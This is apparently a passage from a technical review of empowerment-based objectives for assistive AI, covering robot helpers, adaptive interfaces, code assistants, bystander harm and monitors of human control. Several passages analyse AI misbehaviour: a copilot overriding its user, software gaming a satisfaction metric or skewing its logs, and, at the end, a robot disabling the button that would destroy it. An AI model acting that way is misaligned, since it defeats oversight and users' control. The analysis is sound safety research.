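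The evidence for these companions is mostly descriptive. A thesis summary published by the Game AI Research Group (2020) describes two "qualitative, observational vignette studies" of companions and adversaries in a custom-made game. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) states that the method should work in games where progress towards the goal also gives the player more options, for example through better weapons or more resources. The same paper reverses the sign of the player's empowerment to produce enemies.

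### Assistance via empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) applied empowerment to machines that learn to assist, and tested the approach with people. Such machines usually infer a person's goal from their actions and then help them reach it. The paper illustrates the risk of a wrong inference with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers door B and opens only that one. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening door A would not increase the person's empowerment because it is too small for them, and nor would opening door D, because it leads to the same place as C.

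They add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the machine has, such as a penalty for collisions:

$$R(s)=R_{\text{original}}(s)+c\,\mathfrak{E}_H(s)$$

The weight c sets how much empowerment counts. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, searches for behaviour with a high total reward over time.

Their first test used a grid in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the person's goal. It knows only that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell. To estimate empowerment, it samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

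| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

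Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The simulated person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the person's way. But empowerment was slower than goal inference when goal inference had a short and correct list of goals, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two.

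Counting final states doesn't work for continuous positions, and Du and colleagues needed a calculation fast enough to run while people played, so they replaced empowerment with the variance of the final states of a few random trajectories. In the grid, 99 to 100 per cent of trials using this substitute succeeded, but they took more steps.

Variance measures how spread out the outcomes are, while capacity depends on how many of them the person can tell apart. Suppose one arm can put a cup 10 centimetres to the left or right of the middle, and another can put it in eight places at 2-centimetre intervals, from 7 centimetres left to 7 centimetres right. If all places are equally likely, the variance is 100 for the first arm and 21 for the second, but the first has a capacity of 1 bit and the second 3 bits. Random disturbances also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and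 colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in assumes the noise is low and uniform.

Du and colleagues tested the variance bonus in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learning copilot could override the player's commands. Its inputs were the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. One copilot was rewarded only for successful landings, while another also received the bonus, calculated from ten random trajectories. In simulations, a pilot that took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of attempts without a copilot, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the copilot that received the bonus. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the two copilots did about equally well.

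Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Their average success rate was 17 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one that had the bonus. They agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also gave it a higher average score for leaving them enough control, 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the craft became steadier but that they lost some control over the left and right thrusters.

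This may be because Du and colleagues' calculation treats the player and copilot as one agent, which can hide a loss of control by the player. The bonus depends on the state of the craft, and the random trajectories show where its thrusters could take it, whoever operates them. With a large weight on the bonus, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered. A hovering craft can still go in many directions.

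### Interfaces that adapt to their users

Each button in the lander had a fixed meaning. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) applies an information objective to the interface, the program that translates a person's signals into commands. The interface adapts to increase the mutual information between commands and their effects, while the person adapts to the interface.

Suppose the operator controls the arm with four hand gestures, but the interface translates two of them as "left" and the other two as "right". If she uses all four equally often, each gesture conveys 1 bit of information to the arm. An interface that gave each gesture its own direction would raise this to 2 bits, without anyone having to label her gestures or tell the interface what she was trying to do. The boundary here is between her hand and the interface, so a steadier arm alone could not improve the objective.

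The figure measures her realised influence, because it depends on the gestures she makes. If she never used two of the four, distinguishing those two would not raise it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, criticise this method and earlier ones for looking only one step ahead. Training does not reward the interface for a command whose benefits appear later. The objective also rewards any consistent translation, including one that reverses left and right.

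### Learning from what people do

Myers and colleagues wanted an objective that looks further ahead and still works when a person's surroundings are too complex for random trajectories. They use effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry into the future:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(A^H_t;S^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the behaviour of the human and the robot, and $S^+$ is the state some random number of steps after time t. The horizon is set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, the value in most of their experiments, the average look-ahead is about ten steps. The outcome is the state of the whole environment, which they assume both the human and the robot can see.

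They estimate this quantity with a pair of contrastive scores like those Song and colleagues later used for language-model agents. The difference between the two scores is the robot's reward. The robot learns to maximise the total reward over time, so it can give up some of the person's influence now to gain more later. A version that maximised only the immediate reward did far worse.

Myers and colleagues also prove a connection between effective empowerment and what the person wants. For γ close enough to 1,

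$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where J is the reward that the person obtains on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how strongly they favour better actions over worse ones. Their argument starts from the observation that, in the very long run, today's action predicts the future only through what it reveals about the person's goal. Effective empowerment is therefore no larger than the information that actions give about goals. Somebody whose options are all about equally good chooses almost at random, so their actions reveal little. If the actions reveal a lot, some options must be much better than others, and the person must be obtaining at least a certain reward.

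If every state can be reached and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, the result guarantees a minimum for the average reward, J. When effective empowerment is 0.04 nats, that minimum is 0.54 if β is 1 but only 0.054 if β is 10, so for the same effective empowerment the guarantee is weaker for a person who chooses well. The assumption about goals also doesn't hold for operators, who don't want every arrangement of cups equally often, and a minimum for the average over goals doesn't guarantee any reward to one person with one goal.

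Myers and colleagues describe mutual information geometrically, as the distance between the average future and the most distant future that a single action can bring about. This is right for capacity but not in general for effective empowerment, as the gap between the two bounds for the gate's unreliable button showed.

They tested the method in Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, the new method learnt more slowly than the older one but eventually did as well. With more blocks, the new method earned much more reward, and the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

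| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant did surprisingly well, and only effective empowerment clearly beat it in all three kitchens. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the trained assistant waited until the human put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Filling a different pot that was already nearly full might have produced a dish sooner, but the human's choice of pot had more influence if the assistant followed it.

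An assistant guided by effective empowerment depends on the person's habits. It can support what the person tries to do instead of everything they could do, but an option they never use adds nothing to the measure. The assistant must also be able to observe the person's actions. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people, and their experiments each had only one simulated human to assist. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that assisting one person in this way can disempower a bystander.

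### Code assistants that leave decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These models often suggest a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues want the model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

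Their method, called Empower, prepares training examples from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and asks how much of the remaining text the assistant should learn to supply. A language model estimates the probability of each token, a word or part of a word, given everything before it. The example runs on for as long as

$$-\log_2 \hat{p}(\text{continuation}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta$$

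so the probability of the whole continuation must stay above $2^{-\eta}$. The model that makes these estimates sees the code but not the problem that the code is meant to solve. Otherwise it could predict many of the decisions as well.

Suppose a programmer has typed the start of a loop. The model gives her next four tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.97, and gives the fifth, the name of the function she calls, a probability of 0.3. The combined probability is 0.89 for the first four tokens and 0.27 for all five. Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32 bits in their simulations, which puts the lower limit on the combined probability at 0.80, so the training example ends just before the function name. In their study with people they set η to 4 bits, which lowered the limit to 0.0625. The assistant would then learn to write the function name too. Even a choice among ten equally likely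 names would fall within this limit, because it uses only 3.3 of the 4 bits.

The threshold also limits the length of predictable text. If every token had a probability of 0.99, an example with η at 0.32 would end after 22 tokens, whether or not a decision came next. The rule measures accumulated uncertainty, so it finds decisions only when they are the main source of that uncertainty.

Ellis and colleagues connect the rule to empowerment through an upper bound. Let x be the text so far, A the programmer's next token and Y the later text. Then

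$$I(A;Y\mid x)=H(A\mid x)-H(A\mid Y,x)\;\le\;H(A\mid x)$$

If the next token is nearly certain, the uncertainty H(A|x) is close to zero, and so is the programmer's effective empowerment when she types it. She loses little influence if the assistant types it for her. The method estimates this uncertainty from the one token that appears in the training program, so the estimate is rough. If a programmer picks one word nine times in ten and another word otherwise, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when the first word appears and 3.32 bits when the second does.

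High effective empowerment does not show that a decision matters. A programmer who is equally likely to call a loop variable "i" or "j" makes a 1-bit choice, but the program runs the same either way. The choice counts because the text is the sensor. In Ellis and colleagues' model of the task, programmers only add text, so every token they type stays in the program. If Y includes that token, H(A|Y,x) is zero and effective empowerment equals the unpredictability of what they type, so someone who typed at random would score highest.

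Capacity would not identify the decisions either. With a thousand possible tokens, the programmer's one-step capacity would be log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, both in the middle of routine code and at the most important decision in the program. Empower can distinguish these two cases only because it measures what programmers usually write, which makes it less a measure of what they could write.

Capacity would matter again with a different sensor and horizon. Suppose each statement in a program needs three tokens, two of them routine and one a choice among eight, and the programmer has time to type six tokens. Without help, she can complete two statements, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 working programs, or 6 bits. If the assistant types the routine tokens, she can make six choices and reach 8⁶ working programs, or 18 bits. This increase is a good reason to expect such an assistant to empower people,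 but Empower does not calculate it.

### Tests with people and simulated programmers

Eighteen people tried two assistants based on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then with each assistant for 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

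| | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The overall preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance was not. The test must have been one-sided, because 14 people out of 18 gives p = 0.031 in a two-sided test. Empower's acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher, but it made far fewer suggestions, so on these averages people accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. People also deleted fewer characters with Empower, but this may be partly because its suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions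 were of average length, people deleted 22 per cent of Empower's text and 16 per cent of the other assistant's.

People clearly liked the more restrained assistant. To find out whether they liked it because it left decisions to them, a study would have to compare it with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points. Ellis and colleagues chose the looser threshold after people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so people may be happy to hand over some small decisions. The published results do not indicate whether participants solved their problems more often.

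In the simulations, a large language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It accepted or rejected each of the assistant's suggestions and then added up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with Empower, with an assistant trained to write the programmer's next 20 tokens, and with the untrained version of the same model.

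| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained on next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

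Empower did best in every row. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192 per cent over a trained baseline, but only the fourth row comes close to that. With Gemma as the programmer, the improvements over the assistant trained on 20 tokens range from 93 to 151 per cent. With the larger Llama, that assistant was worse than the untrained one every time, so it is a weak baseline. With that same programmer, an untrained Qwen3-8B limited to ten tokens solved 19.8 per cent of the problems, which is within the margin of error of Empower's 21.8.

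Ellis and colleagues also scored each solution by how much the programmer had to read and write to reach it, and Empower again came first. They give no figures for the simulated programmers working alone, so the results rank the assistants but don't show how much any of them helped.

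## When higher empowerment fails the person or a bystander

The definition of empowerment does not guarantee that a person's added influence will be useful to her or harmless to others, though designers who train machines to increase it hope for both.

### Influence over things nobody wants

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a hall who wants to enter one of the four rooms leading off it. The hall also has seven switches that don't affect anything she wants. She has three steps, and at each one she can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot can either let her into the rooms and lock the switches, or free the switches and block the rooms.

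With the switches free, she can flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone at each step. These eight distinguishable options give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events over three steps, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, she can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step and stay there, or never enter one, which gives thirteen courses of events, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore frees the switches, and she never gets into a room.

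With N rooms, m switches and T steps, the board gives T log₂(m + 1) bits of empowerment and real help gives log₂(NT + 1) bits. Empowerment from the board grows in proportion to the number of steps, while empowerment from real help grows only logarithmically. Over five steps, even a single useless switch gives 5 bits, more than the 4.39 bits from four open rooms.

Part of this advantage comes from counting the whole course of events as the outcome. If only the final state counts, a single switch gives at most 1 bit. But three steps at the board can still produce 64 patterns of seven switches, or 6 bits, while a person with access to the rooms can end up in only five places, or 2.32 bits.

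The designer could leave the switches out of the sensor. If S contains only the person's position, the board gives the person 0 bits and the robot opens the rooms. But the designer then has to know which differences matter to people, and the measure in the 2005 papers was meant to work without such knowledge. For a real home, the list of these differences would be long. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is.

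Another defence is to use realised influence. Somebody who wants a room keeps heading for it, so while the rooms are blocked her actions change nothing and her realised influence is 0 bits. When the rooms are open, it is 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply their criticism to a whole line of assistants because none of them refers to the person's goals. These include the assistant by Myers and colleagues that maximises effective empowerment, but in this example it would choose correctly as long as she kept trying the doors. If she gave up and chose at random between the switches and doing nothing, her realised influence would rise to 9 bits, and the assistant would have a reason to keep the rooms blocked.

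### Controls that do the wrong thing

Now suppose the rooms are open but somebody has rewired the controls, so that the command for each room takes her to the wrong room. There are 24 ways to connect four commands to four rooms, and in nine of them no command leads to the right room. Her empowerment is the same in all 24, and her realised influence is too if she keeps giving the command that ought to work.

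Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for unreliable controls as well. In their example, a person has two possible goals. Working controls give her the one she pursues nine times in ten and otherwise fail in a way that reveals nothing about her goal. Rewired controls give her the other goal nine times in ten and otherwise fail in the same way. Someone watching the results would learn 0.9 bits about her goal in both cases, but with the rewired controls she never gets what she wants.

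Unlike in the board example, an assistant that maximises information is indifferent between the rewired controls and the ones that work, so nothing in its training pushes it towards the working controls.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit *First Contact* with an earlier, one-step version of this point. Randomly shuffling an interface's keybindings does not change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. *First Contact* (2022) therefore also rewards the interface for the mutual information between the current state and the user's command. This relies on the assumption that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, so their commands depend less clearly on the situation. That seems reasonable for a user who hesitates, but the added reward would not detect the problem when a user confidently gives the wrong command every time.

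People can also learn. After entering a few wrong rooms, the person in the hall would work out the new wiring and go where she wants. The proof excludes this because it holds her behaviour fixed while the controls change. Rewiring is therefore most serious when she cannot practise, as with an emergency stop she presses once in her life, or when every software update changes the wiring again.

### Losses for other people

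A robot arm that clears the operator's side of the table by pushing crates to her colleague's side raises her empowerment and lowers his. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a 2025 preprint with a revised version in 2026, investigates how often this happens in simulation. It defines the disempowerment of a bystander as

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant in the same place with the same people. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

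This definition concerns what the bystander can bring about, which may differ from what can happen to him. If an assistant opens and shuts a door on its own schedule, he can still reach the next room, but he no longer controls whether he does. The preprint also proves that a bystander must lose overall if the assistant's harmful choices take more from him in total than he gains from everything else it does, which is close to restating the definition.

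The simulations use five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. Each grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant, and the user starts hemmed in by boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal cell and receive a new goal when they arrive. The paper compares assistants with four sets of abilities, in 100 random layouts each. Some assistants maximise the user's empowerment, and others infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

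| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Harm to bystanders is not specific to empowerment as an objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report a range of 27 to 56 per cent, which is correct for the assistants that maximise empowerment, but the range across both objectives is 27 to 96 per cent. The assistants that inferred goals had the higher rate in every row, although the difference is statistically significant only in the last two.

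The paper suggests an explanation for the last row. An assistant that infers goals treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way, and freezing him removes the noise. When an assistant that maximises empowerment calculates what the user could do, it already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gains less by freezing him.

Other losses were less direct. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner, trapped by a box. The assistant could have freed him but learnt to leave the box in place, since the user never had a goal there.

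These percentages count any loss to a bystander, however small. Unless the experiments also required a minimum size or a significance test, an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders would have a positive $D_B$ in about half the layouts by chance. The figures show that losses are common in these grids, but not that helping one person usually harms another.

The algorithm also estimates something narrower than the definition. It tries each of the bystander's possible first moves equally often, has everyone act at random otherwise, and records where he is after three steps. The estimate therefore reflects the boxes around him but not what the trained assistant would do next, so an assistant that always stepped into his path at the last moment could look harmless.

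*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats everyone else's actions as noise in each agent's channel, which gives another way for one person's actions to reduce another's empowerment. Suppose the operator's commands move a shared crate with a variance of 3, and other disturbances have a variance of 1. Her empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 3/1), or 1 bit. If her colleague's commands add a variance of 2 to the noise, her empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 3/3), or 0.5 bits, even if he means no harm.

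In that paper's simulations, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two motorised pendulums, and each acted to maximise its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could get upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum.

Helpers can also lose freedom by helping. When 99 members of a simulated flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of a single leader, they gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could differ from them. They lined up with one another while the leader moved the opposite way.

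An obvious fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests this in 110 further layouts. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The assistant that used the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and nobody has shown that equal weights are right. The assistant also has to know what each bystander is able to do, which is difficult in a public place.

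### Measuring whether people can reach their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that starts from goals. They list the goals a person might have, and represent each as the set of states that would satisfy it. The robot does not try to find out which goal she actually has. For every goal g on the list, it calculates how well she would do if she pursued it:

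$$C_h(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the next state, and $\gamma_h$ is a number below 1 that makes late success count for less. Without this discount, C is goal attainment, the probability that she would reach g. The person's individual power adds these values up:

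$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can achieve any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, rewards reliability. Suppose one arm can do two jobs with certainty, and another can do four jobs, each with a 50% chance of success. If ζ were 1, both arms would give the operator 1 bit. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham recommend, the first arm still gives 1 bit and the second gives 0.

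They derive the form of this sum from axioms. For example, the sum should stay the same if we add a goal that the person cannot reach or swap the names of two goals.

If the list of goals contains only the four rooms, the person in the hall has 2 bits of individual power when the rooms are open. When the robot frees the switches instead, or when rewired commands take her to the wrong rooms, she attains none of the goals. The sum is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite values by requiring every state to satisfy some goal on the list, which keeps individual power at 0 bits or above.

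For a single choice by a fully rational person, with each outcome as a goal and ζ at 1, individual power is provably at least as large as empowerment. With the gate's unreliable button, for example, the operator can be sure of a shut gate and has an even chance of an open one, so her individual power is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, while her empowerment is 0.322 bits. The relation can fail if the model of the person allows for mistakes, which lower individual power but not empowerment.

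### Sharing power among people and over time

To combine the individual power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure protects whoever has least. Suppose ξ is 1 and the operator and her colleague have 1 bit each, so P is 0. An assistant could raise her to 10 bits by reducing him to none. A plain sum would rise from 2 to 10 bits, but P falls slightly below 0. With this value of ξ, no gain for one person can make up for the loss of another's last bit. With ξ at 2, even unlimited gains for three people could not.

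A further formula covers the future:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[X^{\rho}\right],\qquad X=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_r^{k}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

Here X adds up a penalty for low power now and at every later step k, discounted by $\gamma_r$. The number η penalises ups and downs in power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty about which future will occur. If both are 1 and we ignore the discount, two moments with a P of 1 each give an L of 0. A moment with a P of 0 followed by one with a P of 2 gives −0.32, so the robot would prefer the steady course. The robot favours actions that lead to a high L but does not always take the one with the highest, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which a robot that maximised it fully might sacrifice.

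### The list of goals and the model of the person

The repair depends on which goals someone puts on the list. If the list included every pattern of the seven switches, the board would again score higher than the open rooms. She could produce 64 patterns within three steps, which gives 6 bits. The open rooms would give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, counting the present pattern as a goal she has already attained. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the result, for example when a list divides some goals into more variants than others. One alternative in their appendix avoids the choice by making every possible state a goal, but then the switch patterns count again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot rewarded for individual power could manipulate the choice of goals itself, and they leave that problem to another manuscript.

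The robot also needs a model of how the person behaves when she pursues each goal. This is an advantage when the model is good, since it can allow for human error. Suppose a robot offers a menu of k options to someone who picks the one she wants with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, so a larger β means fewer mistakes. Capacity always favours a longer menu. Individual power is highest near

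$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

which is about 19 options for β = 3 and ζ = 2. But with 19 options she would pick the right one only 53 per cent of the time. Most people would call that menu too long, and a designer who agreed would have to raise ζ. At 3, the best length is nine or ten options, and she picks correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

Human error also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once. It rises to 0.96 when the robot asks once for confirmation, then falls with further questions because the added delay outweighs the gain in accuracy.

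If the robot's model of the person is wrong, the problem of the rewired controls returns. A robot that assumes the person knows the new wiring would calculate that she has full power even while she walks into the wrong rooms. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking" and call for independent attempts to break their approach. Their evidence so far consists of proofs and small worked examples, with no experiments on people or trained machines.

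### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, connect individual power with empowerment through a third quantity that they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the course of events ξ:

$$\mathrm{Rev}(s)=I(G;\xi\mid s)$$

Goal revelation measures how much an observer who did not know her goal would learn about it by watching what happens. With N equally likely goals it is at most log₂ N bits, and it is zero if she behaves the same way whatever she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

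$$B(s)\;\le\;\mathrm{Rev}(s)\;\le\;I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The last two terms are realised influence and empowerment. B is a minimum that follows from goal attainment. To see where it comes from, suppose that no course of events satisfies two goals, and an observer always guesses that the person wanted whatever she got. If she usually gets what she wants, the guess is usually right, so events must carry information about her goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, turns the success rate into bits. If e is the average chance that she fails to attain her goal, then with ζ at 1

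$$B=\log_2 N+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

as long as she does at least as well as random guessing; otherwise B is zero. For an operator who wants one of four cups and gets it nine times in ten, B is 1.37 bits.

The middle inequality holds because her goal can affect events only through her actions, so events cannot contain more information about her goal than about her actions. The table shows the chain for the hall with four rooms. Figures are in bits except in the first row.

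| | Switches free, rooms blocked | Rooms open | Rooms open, commands rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the room she wants | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum from attainment, B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Realised influence | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 9 | 3.70 | 3.70 |

A high value in an upper row guarantees something about the rows below it, but not the other way round. If people attain their goals, a designer can conclude that they have influence, but the designer can't tell from their influence alone whether they attain their goals.

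Revelation can fall short of its maximum for two reasons. First, different goals may lead to the same behaviour, as when the operator fetches the same cup for two guests. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, events can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. Second, different behaviour may lead to results that look alike, as when the arm often drops what it carries.

In the random environments where Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared capacity with realised influence, the simulated person pursued each goal deterministically, so realised influence equalled goal revelation. Capacity and revelation therefore agreed on the best state in the same 57.8 per cent of environments, while revelation and the minimum from attainment agreed in only 41.8 per cent. The chain held in all 50,000 states, and the minimum averaged 0.274 bits, a little over half the average revelation.

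The disagreements were mostly mild. On average, the state with the highest revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for capacity. But agreement weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew. These environments had no useless switches or rewired commands, and adding either could remove the agreement completely.

Both preprints are recent, Heitzig and Potham's from August 2026 and that of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues from November 2026. The second includes a statement that the language model Claude drafted the text, derived the mathematics and wrote the code, while one of the three human authors directed the work and revised the prose. Other instances of Claude, and Google's Gemini, looked for errors. The human authors take full responsibility, but checks by similar models are weaker evidence than checks by independent mathematicians. Anyone can confirm the figures for the hall by counting,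 and the main inequalities rest on established theorems, but the general proofs need more scrutiny before a designer relies on them.

### A monitor for machines in use

The minimum B requires the chance of success for every goal on the list, including goals that nobody pursued. A log of real use does not contain that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second minimum, the satisfaction floor, from two averages that a log can supply. One is the share of sessions $\bar P$ in which the person attained the goal she was pursuing. The other is the average number of listed goals $\bar K$ that a session satisfied, whether or not she wanted them. With N goals, $q=\bar K/N$ is how often a goal picked at random would have come true anyway. Then

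$$\mathrm{Rev}(s)\;\ge\;\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{q}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}$$

The right-hand side compares the success rate with the rate expected by chance. Unlike B, this comparison still works if one session can satisfy several goals.

Suppose an arm delivers one of four cups each session, and the log records which cup the operator asked for. If she gets the right one in 90 per cent of sessions, the floor is 1.37 bits. If a software update lowers her success rate to 50 per cent, the floor drops to 0.21 bits, and the manufacturer has an early sign that people are losing control.

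The analyst also has to check whether $\bar P$ is above or below q, because the floor can rise when the arm gets worse. If the update meant she never got the cup she asked for, the floor would rise to 0.42 bits, because the cup she got would still give some information about the one she wanted. If the arm instead put all four cups on the table every time, she would always get her cup, but the arm would score 0 bits because the result wouldn't depend on what she asked for.

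The same example shows why the floor would make a bad training signal. Software rewarded for a higher floor could raise it above 0.21 bits by always bringing the wrong cup. It might also learn to influence the records, such as by asking "Did you get what you wanted?" only after sessions that went well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement". They intend the floor for people who supervise the machine.

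Even as a monitor, the formula can mislead, because it assumes that all goals are equally common. An operator who always wanted the red cup would convey no information by getting it, yet with 90 per cent success and one cup per session the formula would still give 1.37 bits. Users may also stop asking for things the machine does badly. The success rate would then rise even though they could do less, and this would not appear in the log unless somebody recorded the requests they had given up on.

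### Influence and reliance

A person can have a lot of influence through a machine she should not rely on. After a few tries at the board, the person in the hall can predict exactly what each switch will do, but she would be unwise to count on the board to get her into a room. As with the arm that predictably smashes cups, trust has to depend on what she wants as well as on how precise her beliefs are.

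An operator's trust in her arm is well calibrated when it matches the arm's true success rate, so goal attainment is closer to what she needs to know. Individual power does not give her that rate, because it pools all her goals and treats them as equally important. Suppose she has four goals, including stopping the arm in an emergency. With ζ at 2, she gets 1.58 bits from an arm that always achieves the other three goals but never stops, and the same from an arm that achieves each of the four 87 per cent of the time. Before she relies on either arm, she should ask for its success rate at stopping.

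She also needs to know what happens if the arm breaks down. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot should plan as if it had some chance of failing at every step, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. Under their basic objective, a robot could increase people's power by making itself indispensable. In one of their examples, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would end its help permanently.

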